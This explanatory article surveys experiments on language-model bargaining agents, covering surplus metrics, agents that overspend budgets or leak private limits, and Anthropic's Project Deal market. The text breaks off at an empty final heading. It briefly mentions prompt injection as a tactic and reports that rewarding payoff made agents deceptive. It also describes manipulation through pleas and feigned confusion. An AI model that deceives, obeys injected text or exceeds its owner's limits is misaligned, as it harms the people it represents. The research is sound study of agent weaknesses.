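# How language-model negotiators and shopping agents have been exploited in experiments

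## What counts as exploiting a bargaining agent, and how is the loss measured?

A bargaining agent is a computer program that negotiates a price on somebody's behalf. In the agents covered here, a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Claude reads the other side's messages, writes the replies and decides when to accept. This model is called the agent's base model, and the person or program the agent bargains with is its counterparty. Since 2023, researchers, companies and competition entrants have set such agents to buy and sell, against each other or against people, mostly with imaginary goods and occasionally with real ones. The agents often got worse deals than they needed to accept. Some paid more than the limit they had been given, some sold below cost, and others conceded too early.

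A counterparty can exploit a bargaining agent in two ways. It can practise beforehand against the model it will face, which is called offline rehearsal, or it can use a general weakness, a fault that many models share and that even a counterparty that has never dealt with the agent can use. Swapping the agent's base model may throw off an opponent who rehearsed against the old one, but it will do little about a fault that the new model has too. To tell the two apart, one has to measure what the agent lost and then divide that loss by cause.

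### The standard set-up

In most of the experiments, the experimenter gives the buyer a maximum price it may pay and the seller a minimum price it may accept. Economists call these limits reservation prices. The two sides take turns making offers and arguing in ordinary language until they agree on a price or the negotiation ends without a deal. Neither side sees the other's limit, so neither can tell at the start whether any price would satisfy both.

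*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses a carefully defined bargaining game. The seller posts a listing price for a product from Craigslist or Amazon, and then the buyer and seller alternate turns for at most ten rounds. On its turn, an agent can send a message, make an offer, accept or reject one, look up past prices, or leave.

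Offers made in free conversation can be ambiguous, which makes them hard to measure. A buyer that writes that people usually pay about $40 for an item may be making an offer or only describing the market. Bergemann and colleagues therefore gave their agents one command for binding offers and another for messages, so that software could read every offer and acceptance unambiguously. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) let the agents talk freely and used another model, GPT-4o, to extract the latest price in each round and judge whether the buyer had accepted. This is closer to a real chat, but it is less certain what the two sides agreed.

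The rules also differ on who speaks first. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the buyer opens, and both sides know the retail price. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the buyer and seller name their prices at the same time in every round, and once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint.

### Surplus, deal rate and loss-making deals

Suppose the buyer's limit is $50, the seller's cost is $30, and they settle on $45. The surplus, the total value the deal can divide, is the buyer's limit minus the seller's cost, or $20. The buyer paid $5 less than its limit, so its share of the surplus is 5/20, or 25%. The seller received $15 more than its cost, so its share is 75%. If b is the buyer's limit, c is the seller's cost and p is the price, the buyer's share is (b − p)/(b − c) and the seller's is (p − c)/(b − c).

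Experimenters can calculate this only because they set both limits. In a real shop, nobody can see the most a customer would have paid, so the owner has to measure losses in cash. Some experiments report a discount instead. Zhu and colleagues measured how far the buyer brought the price down from retail, which works well for comparing agents on the same goods but doesn't show how much further the price could have fallen. If the $45 item had a retail price of $90, the buyer would have halved the price and still received only a quarter of the surplus.

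Surplus share covers only completed deals, so it has to be read together with the deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. A buyer who demands 80% of the surplus and gets it in four negotiations out of ten averages 32% of the available surplus, less than the 45% averaged by a buyer who settles for 50% and closes nine times in ten. Bergemann and colleagues ranked their models by multiplying surplus share by deal rate. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, as a seller, took 72.6% of the surplus when it closed and closed 91.7% of the time, for a score of 66.6%. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the seller running on GPT-4o-mini earned the highest average profit rate per completed sale of any model, but its total profit was low because it completed so few sales.

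Failed deals also mean that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Suppose an ordinary buyer gets 40% of the surplus from a seller and every negotiation closes. A cleverer buyer gets 70% when a deal closes, but one negotiation in ten collapses. If a collapse counts as zero, the buyer's average rises from 0.40 to 0.63 and the seller's falls from 0.60 to 0.27. The seller loses 0.33, the buyer gains 0.23, and neither gets the remaining 0.10. For this reason, *Used Car Salesbots?* reports total surplus, which a pair gains in full whenever it closes at any price, separately from how far the price favours the seller. Delay can also reduce the value of a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), on supply-chain contracts, reports the share of the possible surplus that each pair realised, both with and without a discount for each round of talks.

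An agent can also make a loss-making deal, in which it pays more than its limit or sells for less than its limit. This is worse than getting a small share of the gains, because the agent would have done better to walk away. When the seller's cost is above the buyer's limit, any deal loses money for at least one side, so the right deal rate is zero. Bergemann and colleagues included 200 such cases in a set of 600 listings. An average deal rate over all 600 would have been nearly meaningless, because a high rate is good in the other 400 listings and bad in these 200.

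Researchers score loss-making deals differently, which affects the totals. Bergemann and colleagues leave such deals out of surplus share and report their frequency separately. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each negotiation a single score. The buyer receives its surplus share if it closes a deal within budget, zero if the talks fail, and −1 as soon as it offers more than its budget or breaks the required format. Under that rule, an untrained buyer with a 24% share on completed deals and a 73% deal rate averaged 0.013, whereas multiplying share by deal rate would have given about 0.18. Much of the gap comes from the penalty, since this buyer bid over its budget in about one negotiation in ten.

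### When a bad deal is exploitation

A buyer who gets a 25% share has not necessarily been exploited, because an even split is only one possible outcome. In a strict test for games of this general kind, game theorists freeze an agent, train a new opponent solely to beat it, and use the opponent's winnings to estimate the agent's exploitability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this test to an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game.

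Measuring exploitation in haggling also requires a baseline, because even a weak opponent usually gains something. The natural baseline is what an ordinary opponent with no special preparation gets from the same agent. In this sense, an agent is exploited when a counterparty gets more from it than the ordinary opponent does and the agent is worse off as a result. Loss-making deals need no baseline, because the agent should have refused any deal beyond its own limit.

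### Four reasons why one side does better

A counterparty that beats the baseline may owe this to four different things, and a single score mixes them all together.

An agent's share of the surplus depends partly on its role. Whoever names a price first can influence the rest of the negotiation, and in Bergemann and colleagues' design that is always the seller. They isolated the effect by putting the same model on both sides. When DeepSeek-V3-0324 negotiated against itself, the surplus split almost evenly, with 48.5% going to the buyer and 51.5% to the seller. When OpenAI's o3 did the same, the buyer got 32.3% and the seller 67.7%. Both pairs followed the same rules, so the value of the seller's role evidently depends on how hard the model in that role presses its advantage. A fair comparison therefore has every model play both roles.

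A stronger base model may also bargain better against everyone. A round robin, in which every model meets every other over the same goods, can show this. Bergemann and colleagues ran five models in all 25 pairings of buyer and seller, using the same 600 listings for each, so that luck with the items could not favour any model.

The counterparty may instead have a tactic that works on most models. An extreme opening price can act as an anchor, pulling the final price towards itself. A message can carry text that the agent wrongly treats as instructions, which is prompt injection. Neither tactic requires knowledge of the particular model on the other side. But a claim that a tactic works on most models needs evidence, and some well-regarded tactics turn out to work less widely than they seemed to. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*,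 wrote seven instructions for negotiating agents, including to be cunning, to act desperate and to value fairness. They played each against all seven and found that none was best throughout.

They also proved that for any fixed strategy in their two negotiation games, there is some opponent against whom it earns at most 1/N of what the best strategy would earn, where N is the number of possible messages. For example, a seller might give way only after reading one particular sentence. Any buyer's strategy has some sentence that it almost never writes, so it gets almost nothing from a seller who is waiting for that sentence. Real agents presumably don't behave this way, but the result means that no single tactic works well enough against every opponent to make tuning pointless.

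Finally, the counterparty may have tuned its play against this particular model, either by rewriting its own instructions after many trial runs or through training. Bergemann and colleagues, for instance, trained small open models against GPT-4.1 as a fixed opponent.

This kind of rehearsal is possible because many agents run on base models that anyone can rent or download. Someone who expects to face such an agent can privately test tactics on its base model thousands of times, at little cost and without consequences for failure, and keep whatever works. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations for a single tournament, using models with list prices between $0.27 and $2.00 per million input tokens (word-pieces).

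Whether rehearsing against a model helps depends on how stable its habits are. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) offers some evidence on this from a much simpler game, matching pennies. Each player picks one of two options, and one player wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses money at this game. Foster had six models play, used half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's best option, and scored that option on the other half. Although the models had a random-number tool available, the opponent still earned about 4 to 14 percent more against four of them than perfect play would allow. Against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, Foster could not distinguish the gain from zero. Matching pennies is very different from bargaining, and Foster expects experience with one agent to help against others only where they run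 the same model under similar instructions. Owners normally keep their agents' instructions private, so someone who rehearses on the bare model is practising against an approximation of the agent.

### Separating rehearsal from general weakness

A little notation makes the central question precise. Write V(s, o) for the average payoff that strategy s earns against opponent o, with failed talks counted as zero. Let s0 be an untuned strategy, and let sA be the strategy that results from tuning s0 on model A. The total gain from practice is then

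V(sA, A) − V(s0, A).

Now take both strategies to a different model B, on which nobody has practised. The part of the advantage that survives is the carried-over gain,

V(sA, B) − V(s0, B).

To find out what practice on exactly the right model adds, one also has to tune a strategy sB on B and compare it with sA on B. This is the model-specific gain,

V(sB, B) − V(sA, B).

The drop in the tuned strategy's score between A and B doesn't by itself show how much of its advantage depended on knowing A. Suppose it earns 0.70 against A and 0.50 against B. Much of the advantage could have depended on knowing A, or B may be a tougher bargainer against whom everyone earns less. The invented payoffs below show two situations with the same drop.

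| | B is tougher than A | B is slightly softer than A |
|---|---|---|
| V(s0, A) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| V(sA, A) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| V(s0, B) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| V(sA, B) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| V(sB, B) | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Total gain | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Carried-over gain | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Model-specific gain | 0.05 | 0.30 |

With the tough B, everything learned on A still works, and the score is lower only because the opponent is harder. With the soft B, almost nothing carries over, and a strategy tuned on B does far better. A steady score can mislead in the same way. If the tuned strategy earned 0.70 against both models but the untuned one already earned 0.68 against B, the practice on A would have added almost nothing against B.

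Measuring the model-specific gain requires comparing sA, the strategy tuned on A, with sB, the strategy tuned on B, when both face B. Subtracting the carried-over gain from the total gain doesn't work, because B may leave less to gain than A does. If no strategy can earn more than 0.30 against B and the untuned strategy earns 0.20, the carried-over gain cannot exceed 0.10, however general the tactic. A strategy that gained 0.30 on A and the full 0.10 on B would seem to have lost two thirds of its gain, yet tuning on B directly would do no better. Both strategies should start from the same base model and get the same amount of practice, or the difference will partly reflect effort.

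Reinforcement-learning researchers encountered a simpler form of this problem before language models could negotiate. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes training pairs of game-playing programs together in separate but identical runs, then compares how the programs did with their own partners and with partners from other runs. On one small map, they earned 34.2% less on average with partners from other runs. That drop could serve as a measure by itself because all the partners came from the same kind of training and none was tougher by design, which can't be assumed of two commercial language models.

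An experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues shows how much the baseline can change the interpretation of a result. Their trained buyer scored 0.77 against the seller model it had practised on but 0.41 against GPT-5.4, which it had never faced. The untrained buyer's score also fell, from 0.01 to −0.27, so about 0.68 of the 0.75 gain from training carried over to the new seller. Part of that gain would help against any seller, because the trained buyer had almost stopped bidding over its own budget. They did not train a buyer against GPT-5.4, so the model-specific gain is unknown.

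## What do agents lose when nobody has prepared against them?

When neither side has practised against the other, any loss not explained by role or base model points to a general weakness rather than an opponent's rehearsal. Researchers have run many thousands of such negotiations since 2023, mostly on models that have since been replaced, so it matters which faults later studies have also found.

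### Nine models haggling over cars, gadgets and houses

Zhu and colleagues collected the retail prices of 100 real vehicles, electronic devices and properties. Sellers rarely publish what they paid, so GPT-4o estimated each product's wholesale cost from its details and the usual margins in its industry. Only the seller saw this estimate. The researchers told the seller never to go below wholesale and the buyer never to go over a budget.

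The base models were OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Every model bought from and sold to every model, including itself. The researchers drew 50 products and had each pair negotiate over each product five times, with a different buyer's budget each time. For a Toyota Camry in their collection, with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596, the five budgets are $32,394 (120% of retail), $26,995, $24,296 (halfway between retail and wholesale), $21,596 and $17,277 (80% of wholesale). At the lowest budget, no price can satisfy both sides. Talks still going after 30 rounds counted as failures.

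To measure the cost of using a weak model, the researchers treated R1 as strong and GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models as weak, and compared 39 cases in which every pairing had closed a deal. R1 got 6.11% off the retail price when buying from another R1, 11.27% from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, 13.09% from the smaller Qwen and 17.35% from GPT-3.5. When the weak models bought from R1, they got discounts of 5.08%, 3.14% and 2.99% respectively.

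Zhu and colleagues express these gaps as a share of the whole payment, with the weak buyers overpaying by 1 to 2% and the weak sellers earning 7 to 14% less. Both ranges understate the gaps. The buyers were bargaining only over a discount, and GPT-3.5 got about half the discount that R1 got from the same seller. The sellers' figures are falls in revenue, although Zhu and colleagues also call them lost profit. On the Camry, a 6.11% discount leaves the seller about $3,750 above wholesale, while a 17.35% discount leaves about $715.

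The choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the discounts of the best and worst buyers differed by 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the gap between the best and worst sellers was 14.9 points. Across all budgets, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5 when selling, and R1 earned 12 times as much. A shop that picks a weak model therefore risks more than a shopper who does, at least when everyone can look up the retail price.

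Larger models also got better prices in both roles when Zhu and colleagues set six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, against each other and against R1. This may not extend to other model families. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), which tested GPT and Gemini models, found no consistently strong link between size and bargaining results.

Most of the gap between R1 and the weak models comes from general ability. The faults below are narrower, and several also appear in strong models.

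### Taking deals that the agent should refuse

Zhu and colleagues counted how often their agents made loss-making deals, as a percentage of all negotiations:

| Base model | Buyer went over budget (%) | Seller went below wholesale (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
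| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

No buyer went over budget at the two highest budget levels, so these averages understate how often buyers overspent on low budgets. Across the three lower levels, the overspending rate works out to about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10% for GPT-3.5. o3 got the largest discounts of any buyer, yet it overspent more often than GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3.

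Seller agents sold below cost mostly when the buyer's budget was lowest. Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of cases at that budget, and even o4-mini, which kept to its limit at every other budget, occasionally did. A sale below cost can still exceed the buyer's budget. If the agents settled on $20,000 for the Camry when the buyer had only $17,277, the buyer would have overspent by about $2,700 and the dealer would have lost about $1,600.

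Earlier models were much worse. In *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, Xia, He and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called AmazonHistoryPrice from the price histories of 930 popular Amazon products in 18 categories. They used each product's lowest recorded price as the seller's cost and its highest as the list price, and gave the buyer a private budget, which exceeded the seller's cost for most products but not all. ChatGPT, running a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5, played the seller against each buyer model.

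The buyer's score for each product was its budget minus the price, divided by the absolute difference between budget and cost. A failed negotiation scored zero, so a buyer that refused every offer would have had a total of zero across all products. GPT-4's total was −33.8 and ChatGPT's was −164.5, and open models such as Mistral-7B and Yi-34B were also well below zero.

Most of the losses came from products where a good deal was available. ChatGPT lost 157.7 points on these products over roughly 284 deals, or about 0.56 per deal. For a buyer with a budget of $80 and a seller with a cost of $60, that is equivalent to paying $91. A few products may account for much of this loss, since a small gap between budget and cost magnifies the effect of any overpayment on the score. Where no sensible deal existed, GPT-4 still closed 3 of 44 negotiations, ChatGPT 8 of 42 and Mistral-7B 16 of 38.

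Xia and colleagues then tested OG-Narrator, a method in which a fixed rule sets each offer and the language model only writes the sentence that presents it. The buyers' deal rate rose from 26.67% to 88.88%, and their profits also rose. Evidently, the models could argue reasonably well but were bad at choosing prices.

Researchers have kept using the dataset after the models first tested on it were superseded. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) used it with Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash as both buyer and seller, and found that a trained add-on improved the buyer's results considerably. The add-on was trained on conversations with the same model as seller, so part of the gain may come from practice against that seller. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) used 802 of the dataset's products to train negotiating agents and kept the other 128 for testing.

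Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, had language models negotiate a price on their platform, NegotiationArena. The seller opened, and the two sides had ten turns to agree. When the object cost the seller 40 units to make and was worth 60 to the buyer, GPT-4 did best as the buyer, paying about 41 on average and so taking 19 of the 20 units of surplus. When the researchers reversed the limits, so that the seller valued the object at 60 and the buyer at only 40, buyers running on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-2 and Claude-2.1 all ended up paying more than the object was worth to them.

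Some agents have the opposite problem and keep negotiating when they should leave. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, weak buyer agents with low budgets often kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its lowest, until the 30 rounds ran out. Qwen2.5-7B did this most often. The owner wastes computing time and perhaps misses the chance to buy elsewhere, though this is usually a smaller loss than a loss-making deal.

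### Opening near the limit and then aiming at it

An agent should use its price limit to decide when to walk away. If it treats this as a target, it will accept any price just inside that limit.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, buyers got smaller discounts as their budgets grew, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the best and worst budget levels. Buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price within budget, though they were instructed to get the lowest possible price. The gap overstates how much a larger budget weakens bargaining, because a buyer that keeps to a budget below the retail price can only buy at a discount. A fairer comparison uses only budgets at or above the retail price, which don't force a discount, so any smaller discount there has to come from weaker bargaining.

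In NegotiationArena, GPT-3.5 had a production cost of 40 and instructions to sell for as much as possible. In about 20% of its games, it misstated this goal as selling for 40, which would earn it no profit.

Other agents give up possible gains with their first offer. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), Shah, Agarwal and colleagues had models negotiate over a house. The buyer's instructions set a target of $225,000 and a maximum of $235,000. In one version, the buyer also had a growing family, a wife who wanted to move soon and no other house in view. Without further market information, most models opened at exactly $225,000. GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini made deals around that figure whether the buyer's position was strong or weak. A buyer hoping to pay $225,000 would normally open lower, because every later concession raises the price.

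A habit of meeting in the middle makes a high opening more expensive. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4's next offer, as buyer or seller, tended to fall near the average of the last two prices on the table. Suppose the seller asks for $90 and the buyer's limit is $60. If the buyer opens at $20, the midpoint is $55, which it can afford. If it opens at $55, the midpoint is $72.50, which it cannot. (How strongly openings pull the final price is a question that other experiments have tested more directly.)

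In their oddest result, GPT-4 played a buyer that valued the object at about ten times the seller's production cost. Such a buyer should accept the seller's opening price or offer less, but in 41% of games GPT-4 countered with a price above the one the seller had just asked for, compared with 11% when the buyer had an ordinary valuation. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference. A seller can exploit this buyer without special skill by opening well below what the buyer is prepared to pay.

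### Giving away private figures

Zhu and colleagues found buyers paying more than the listed retail price, mainly when they had large budgets, even though both sides knew that price. In the conversations they examined, the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend, the buyer told it, and the seller then quoted a price close to that figure. The buyer accepted because the quote was within its budget. For the Camry, a buyer with $32,394 to spend could follow its instructions and still agree to $30,000, which is $3,005 above the retail price.

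The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this, but the rest all overpaid to some degree. GPT-4o-mini overpaid even though it had the best record of keeping to its budget. An owner who checked only whether the agent had stayed within budget would have missed the overpayment.

It is less clear how far the buyers were disobeying instructions. Zhu and colleagues say they told buyers to keep the budget secret unless disclosure was necessary, and their outline of the instructions includes that line. But the full prompt in the paper's appendix omits it and tells the buyer only to keep its thoughts and strategy private, which a model could reasonably read as not covering the budget.

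Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, explicitly told their agents not to reveal their scores. Six parties negotiated over a project such as a coastal sports facility. They included the company behind the project, a ministry that could veto it, an environmental group and a workers' union. They had to settle five issues, including the size of a government grant, the location and the hiring rules, which made 720 deals possible. Each party had secret scores for every option and a minimum total it would accept. A deal passed if at least five parties, including the company and the ministry, reached their minimum. About 55 of the 720 deals met this condition.

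GPT-3.5 mentioned its secret scores or minimum in 25% of its public messages, Llama-2-70B in 22%, Mixtral in 12% and Gemini Pro in 6%. The better models rarely did so, with a rate of 2% for Llama-3-70B and 0% for GPT-4. A separate copy of GPT-4 judged whether each message contained a leak, and it could have missed subtler hints. The ranking still agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that the stronger models didn't let sellers push them above the retail price.

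### Yielding to pleas, insults and greed

The faults described so far harm an agent even when its counterparty only asks an ordinary question or opens with an ordinary price. An agent may also give more to someone who begs, bullies or just demands more.

Bianchi and colleagues gave one GPT-4 agent its normal prompt and told the other, which moved second, either to fake desperation and beg, or to be cunning and insult its opponent. For comparison, they also had two normally prompted GPT-4 agents play each other. They ran 80 games of each pairing in three settings: the price negotiation, an exchange of two goods, and a bargaining game over $100 in which the first player holds the money and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Faking desperation raised the begging agent's payoff by about 20%.

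This fits the definition of exploitation well, because the comparison is with an ordinary opponent running on the same model. The begging agent had not practised, and its instruction was only a sentence or two long. But a single version of GPT-4, from November 2023, played both sides, so the 20% gain may not apply to other models.

Insults worked less reliably. In the game over $100, the ordinary second player almost never got more than half. A second player that used insults got the larger share in 82% of games that had a winner, but it also caused more games to end with no agreement. It averaged about $49, much the same as the polite player. Someone bargaining once might take the risk, but a seller dealing with thousands of agents would gain little from insults.

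An opponent's confusion could even lead GPT-4 to concede more. In one of the games, it offered GPT-3.5 an even split of the $100. GPT-3.5, which had no money, proposed an impossible exchange in which both sides paid $50. GPT-4 explained the mistake and raised its offer to $60. GPT-3.5 made the same kind of error again, and GPT-4 gave away $70. Bianchi and colleagues point out that someone could make such errors deliberately as an attack, but they did not test how often this would work.

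In Abdelnabi and colleagues' six-party games, a greedy participant made the whole group less likely to reach a deal. All the agents ran on GPT-4. When all of them were told to compromise, the final deal passed 81% of the time over 20 games. That rate fell to 57% when the researchers told one party to maximise its own score, 65% with two greedy parties, and 27% when the company itself was greedy. With a hostile party trying to make the talks collapse, the rate was 63% when that party chose its own target and 58% when the researchers named one. The named target got a lower score in the final deal.

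Some agents conceded so much that they undermined their own position. In one game, the company needed at least 55 points. It was considering terms worth 56 but accepted a stricter environmental option to please the other parties, which cut its total to 49. It hoped for a 10-point bonus that it would receive only if every party agreed.

It is debatable how much of this is a fault in GPT-4, because the agents had instructions to accommodate the others and to treat any deal above their minimum as better than none. Bianchi and colleagues' ordinary player had no such instructions. The hostile party was also easier to resist than the greedy ones in some respects, because its proposals were so far from everyone else's that other agents often noticed and went with the majority. Demands that look like hard but sincere bargaining may be harder to spot.

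Garcia, Hajkova and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"*, reran the games with GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini and open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The larger open models performed nearly as well as the commercial ones, while those under 10 billion parameters struggled to follow the format or reply coherently. In many scenarios, a single agent working alone found deals about as good as those six agents reached by talking. This makes the 81% success rate weaker evidence of negotiating skill, since a model may just be good at guessing which options the parties would accept. The finding that greedy agents do damage is less affected, because Abdelnabi and colleagues kept the game and model the same and changed only the instructions given to one or two parties.

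In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), people haggled over prices with language models. The models usually made only small concessions and gave sensible reasons for them, but participants who used targeted tricks could get whatever price they liked. An agent can therefore seem to bargain firmly in ordinary talks and still have no defence against a counterparty that uses such tricks.

### Does training for helpfulness cause these faults?

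Companies train chat models to follow instructions and to be helpful and agreeable to the people who talk to them. In a negotiation, the counterparty is the one talking to the agent, so a popular explanation is that the agent treats its opponent as someone to help. That would explain why agents yield to pleas, answer direct questions about their budget and prefer an agreement to a refusal.

This explanation fits other results less well. All nine of Zhu and colleagues' models had been through some training of this kind, yet Qwen2.5-7B overspent more than 30 times as often as GPT-4o-mini. A weak buyer that keeps demanding a lower price for 30 rounds is hardly being too agreeable. Zhu and colleagues also combined the failures into one index, which fell as bargaining strength rose, with a correlation of −0.67. That suggests the failures come from a lack of ability, though the comparison included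 only six models, too few to rule out chance.

Xia and colleagues' results hint at the same thing. When a fixed rule chose the prices, profits multiplied even for a model that had not been through alignment training, the stage that normally teaches a model to behave helpfully. That model had presumably bargained badly on its own, which would mean that a model can be a bad bargainer without helpfulness training. This leaves open whether such training makes a bad bargainer worse.

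Several of the faults have simpler explanations. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' games, 19% of GPT-3.5's proposals fell below its own minimum, compared with 1.4% of GPT-4's, and the transcripts contain many mistakes in adding up points. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 treated negotiating as meeting in the middle, as people often do, even where that made no sense. Models do not always bargain badly. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng and colleagues, 2024) gave models very light instructions and found behaviour that broadly matched what economic theory predicts for rational bargainers.

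Training for a different goal changes how agents bargain. *Used Car Salesbots?* reports that rewarding agents for their bargaining payoff made them deceptive under several training set-ups. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), instructions and extra training based on human preferences both improved the results. But the success of a remedy doesn't show what caused the original problem.

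A proper test of whether helpfulness training causes these losses would compare versions of one pretrained model that differed only in how much of that training they received. Each version would bargain with the same instructions against the same counterparty, and researchers would check separately that the versions were equally good at arithmetic and at following rules. None of the experiments described here did this, so helpfulness training remains a plausible cause of yielding to pleas, but it explains the other losses poorly.

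## Does the stronger model get the better deal, whatever its instructions?

In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, strong models got better prices than weak ones, but the goods were imaginary, so no owner stood to lose anything. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar comparison with its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week classified market held in the company's San Francisco office in December 2025, where Claude agents did all the buying and selling.

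### A market in second-hand goods

Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and each got $100 to spend. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each participant a gift card for $100 plus what their agent had earned from sales, minus what it had spent. Before trading began, Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent.

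The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform. They took turns at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer on someone else's or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language, without checking back with their owners for approval.

Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel with the same people. In Runs A and D, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In Runs B and C, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants could watch Runs A and B on Slack, but they didn't know how the runs differed or which one would count. In Run A, the one that counted, agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

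Nobody had tuned an agent against anyone else's, so such tuning cannot explain any gap between Opus and Haiku users. Runs B and C assigned models at random, so the Opus users should not, on average, have owned better things or set different prices. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model made no difference, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

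| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of an item that each model sold once | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Price when Opus sells | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus buys | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Two extra deals is a large difference, since the average participant in Run A took part in about 5.4 (186 deals among 69 people, counting each deal once for its buyer and once for its seller). But some of the gap may come from Opus agents taking deals away from Haiku agents. If an Opus agent wins a buyer who would otherwise have bought from a Haiku agent, the gap between the two sellers changes by two deals, although the total stays the same. So it doesn't follow that everyone would get two more deals if everyone had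 Opus. Run A, where every agent was Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged almost 199.

### Comparing the same person and the same item

Participants varied a great deal in what they had to offer, and a sample of 69 is small enough for chance to give one model the better sellers. Anthropic dealt with this by comparing each person with themselves. In its statistical model, the number of deals someone completes in a run is

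deals = (a constant for that person) + β × (1 for Opus, 0 for Haiku) + chance variation.

The constant, called a person fixed effect, captures everything about a participant that stays the same between runs, such as their belongings, minimum prices and instructions. Suppose Ann, who has popular things to sell, completes eight deals with Opus and six with Haiku, while Ben completes three with Opus and one with Haiku. Comparing Ann's Opus run with Ben's Haiku run would suggest a gap of seven deals. β measures the gap between each person's own runs, which is two deals for both Ann and Ben.

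The estimate of β depends on people whose model changed between Runs B and C, because someone who had Opus both times provides no comparison. Anthropic counts 28 such participants. To check whether one of the two markets had simply been busier, it added a constant for each run, which changed the estimate only from 2.07 to 2.11.

The same comparison can be made for prices by matching items instead of people. Forty-four items sold in both mixed runs, once through Opus and once through Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. A larger analysis used all 782 sales and gave every item its own constant, so that a bicycle's price was compared only with other prices for that bicycle. It estimated the effects of both the seller's model and the buyer's. Together, these effects imply that an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer would get about $5.13 more for the same item than a Haiku seller facing an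 Opus buyer. Runs A and D had no Haiku agents, so they can't show a difference between models, but their prices make each item's constant more precise.

The unadjusted prices show why the analysis needs a separate constant for each item. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, and the adjusted estimate of the buyer's effect is less than half of that $5.55 gap. Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive items, or Opus sellers may have gotten more out of them than the adjusted estimate allows for.

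Anthropic notes that the median item sold for $12 and that the mean price was $20.05. The price gaps are about a fifth of the median but only 12 or 13% of the mean, which is the better yardstick because a few expensive items can weigh heavily in an average dollar gap. In one example, an Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and a Haiku agent sold it for $35. That $30 difference alone would make up nearly a fifth of the combined gap on the 44 items. It arose partly before any haggling, because Opus opened at $60 and Haiku at $40. Several interested buyers then bid Opus's price up, while Haiku came down.

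Although each person was randomly assigned a model, the sales that took place were not random. An Opus agent that found more eager buyers would get higher prices without bargaining any better, and Anthropic acknowledges that its price estimates might be too high for this reason.

Opus also had some of the weaknesses that researchers had found in older models. In one all-Opus negotiation, an agent looking for a bicycle announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend. Everybody's budget was $100, so the figure was no secret, but sellers could now see that the agent might spend all of it on a bicycle. The owner of a broken folding bike had her agent ask for $75. The buyer offered $55, the seller suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer agreed. With a Haiku seller, the same buyer got the same bike for $38.

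### Whether the owners noticed

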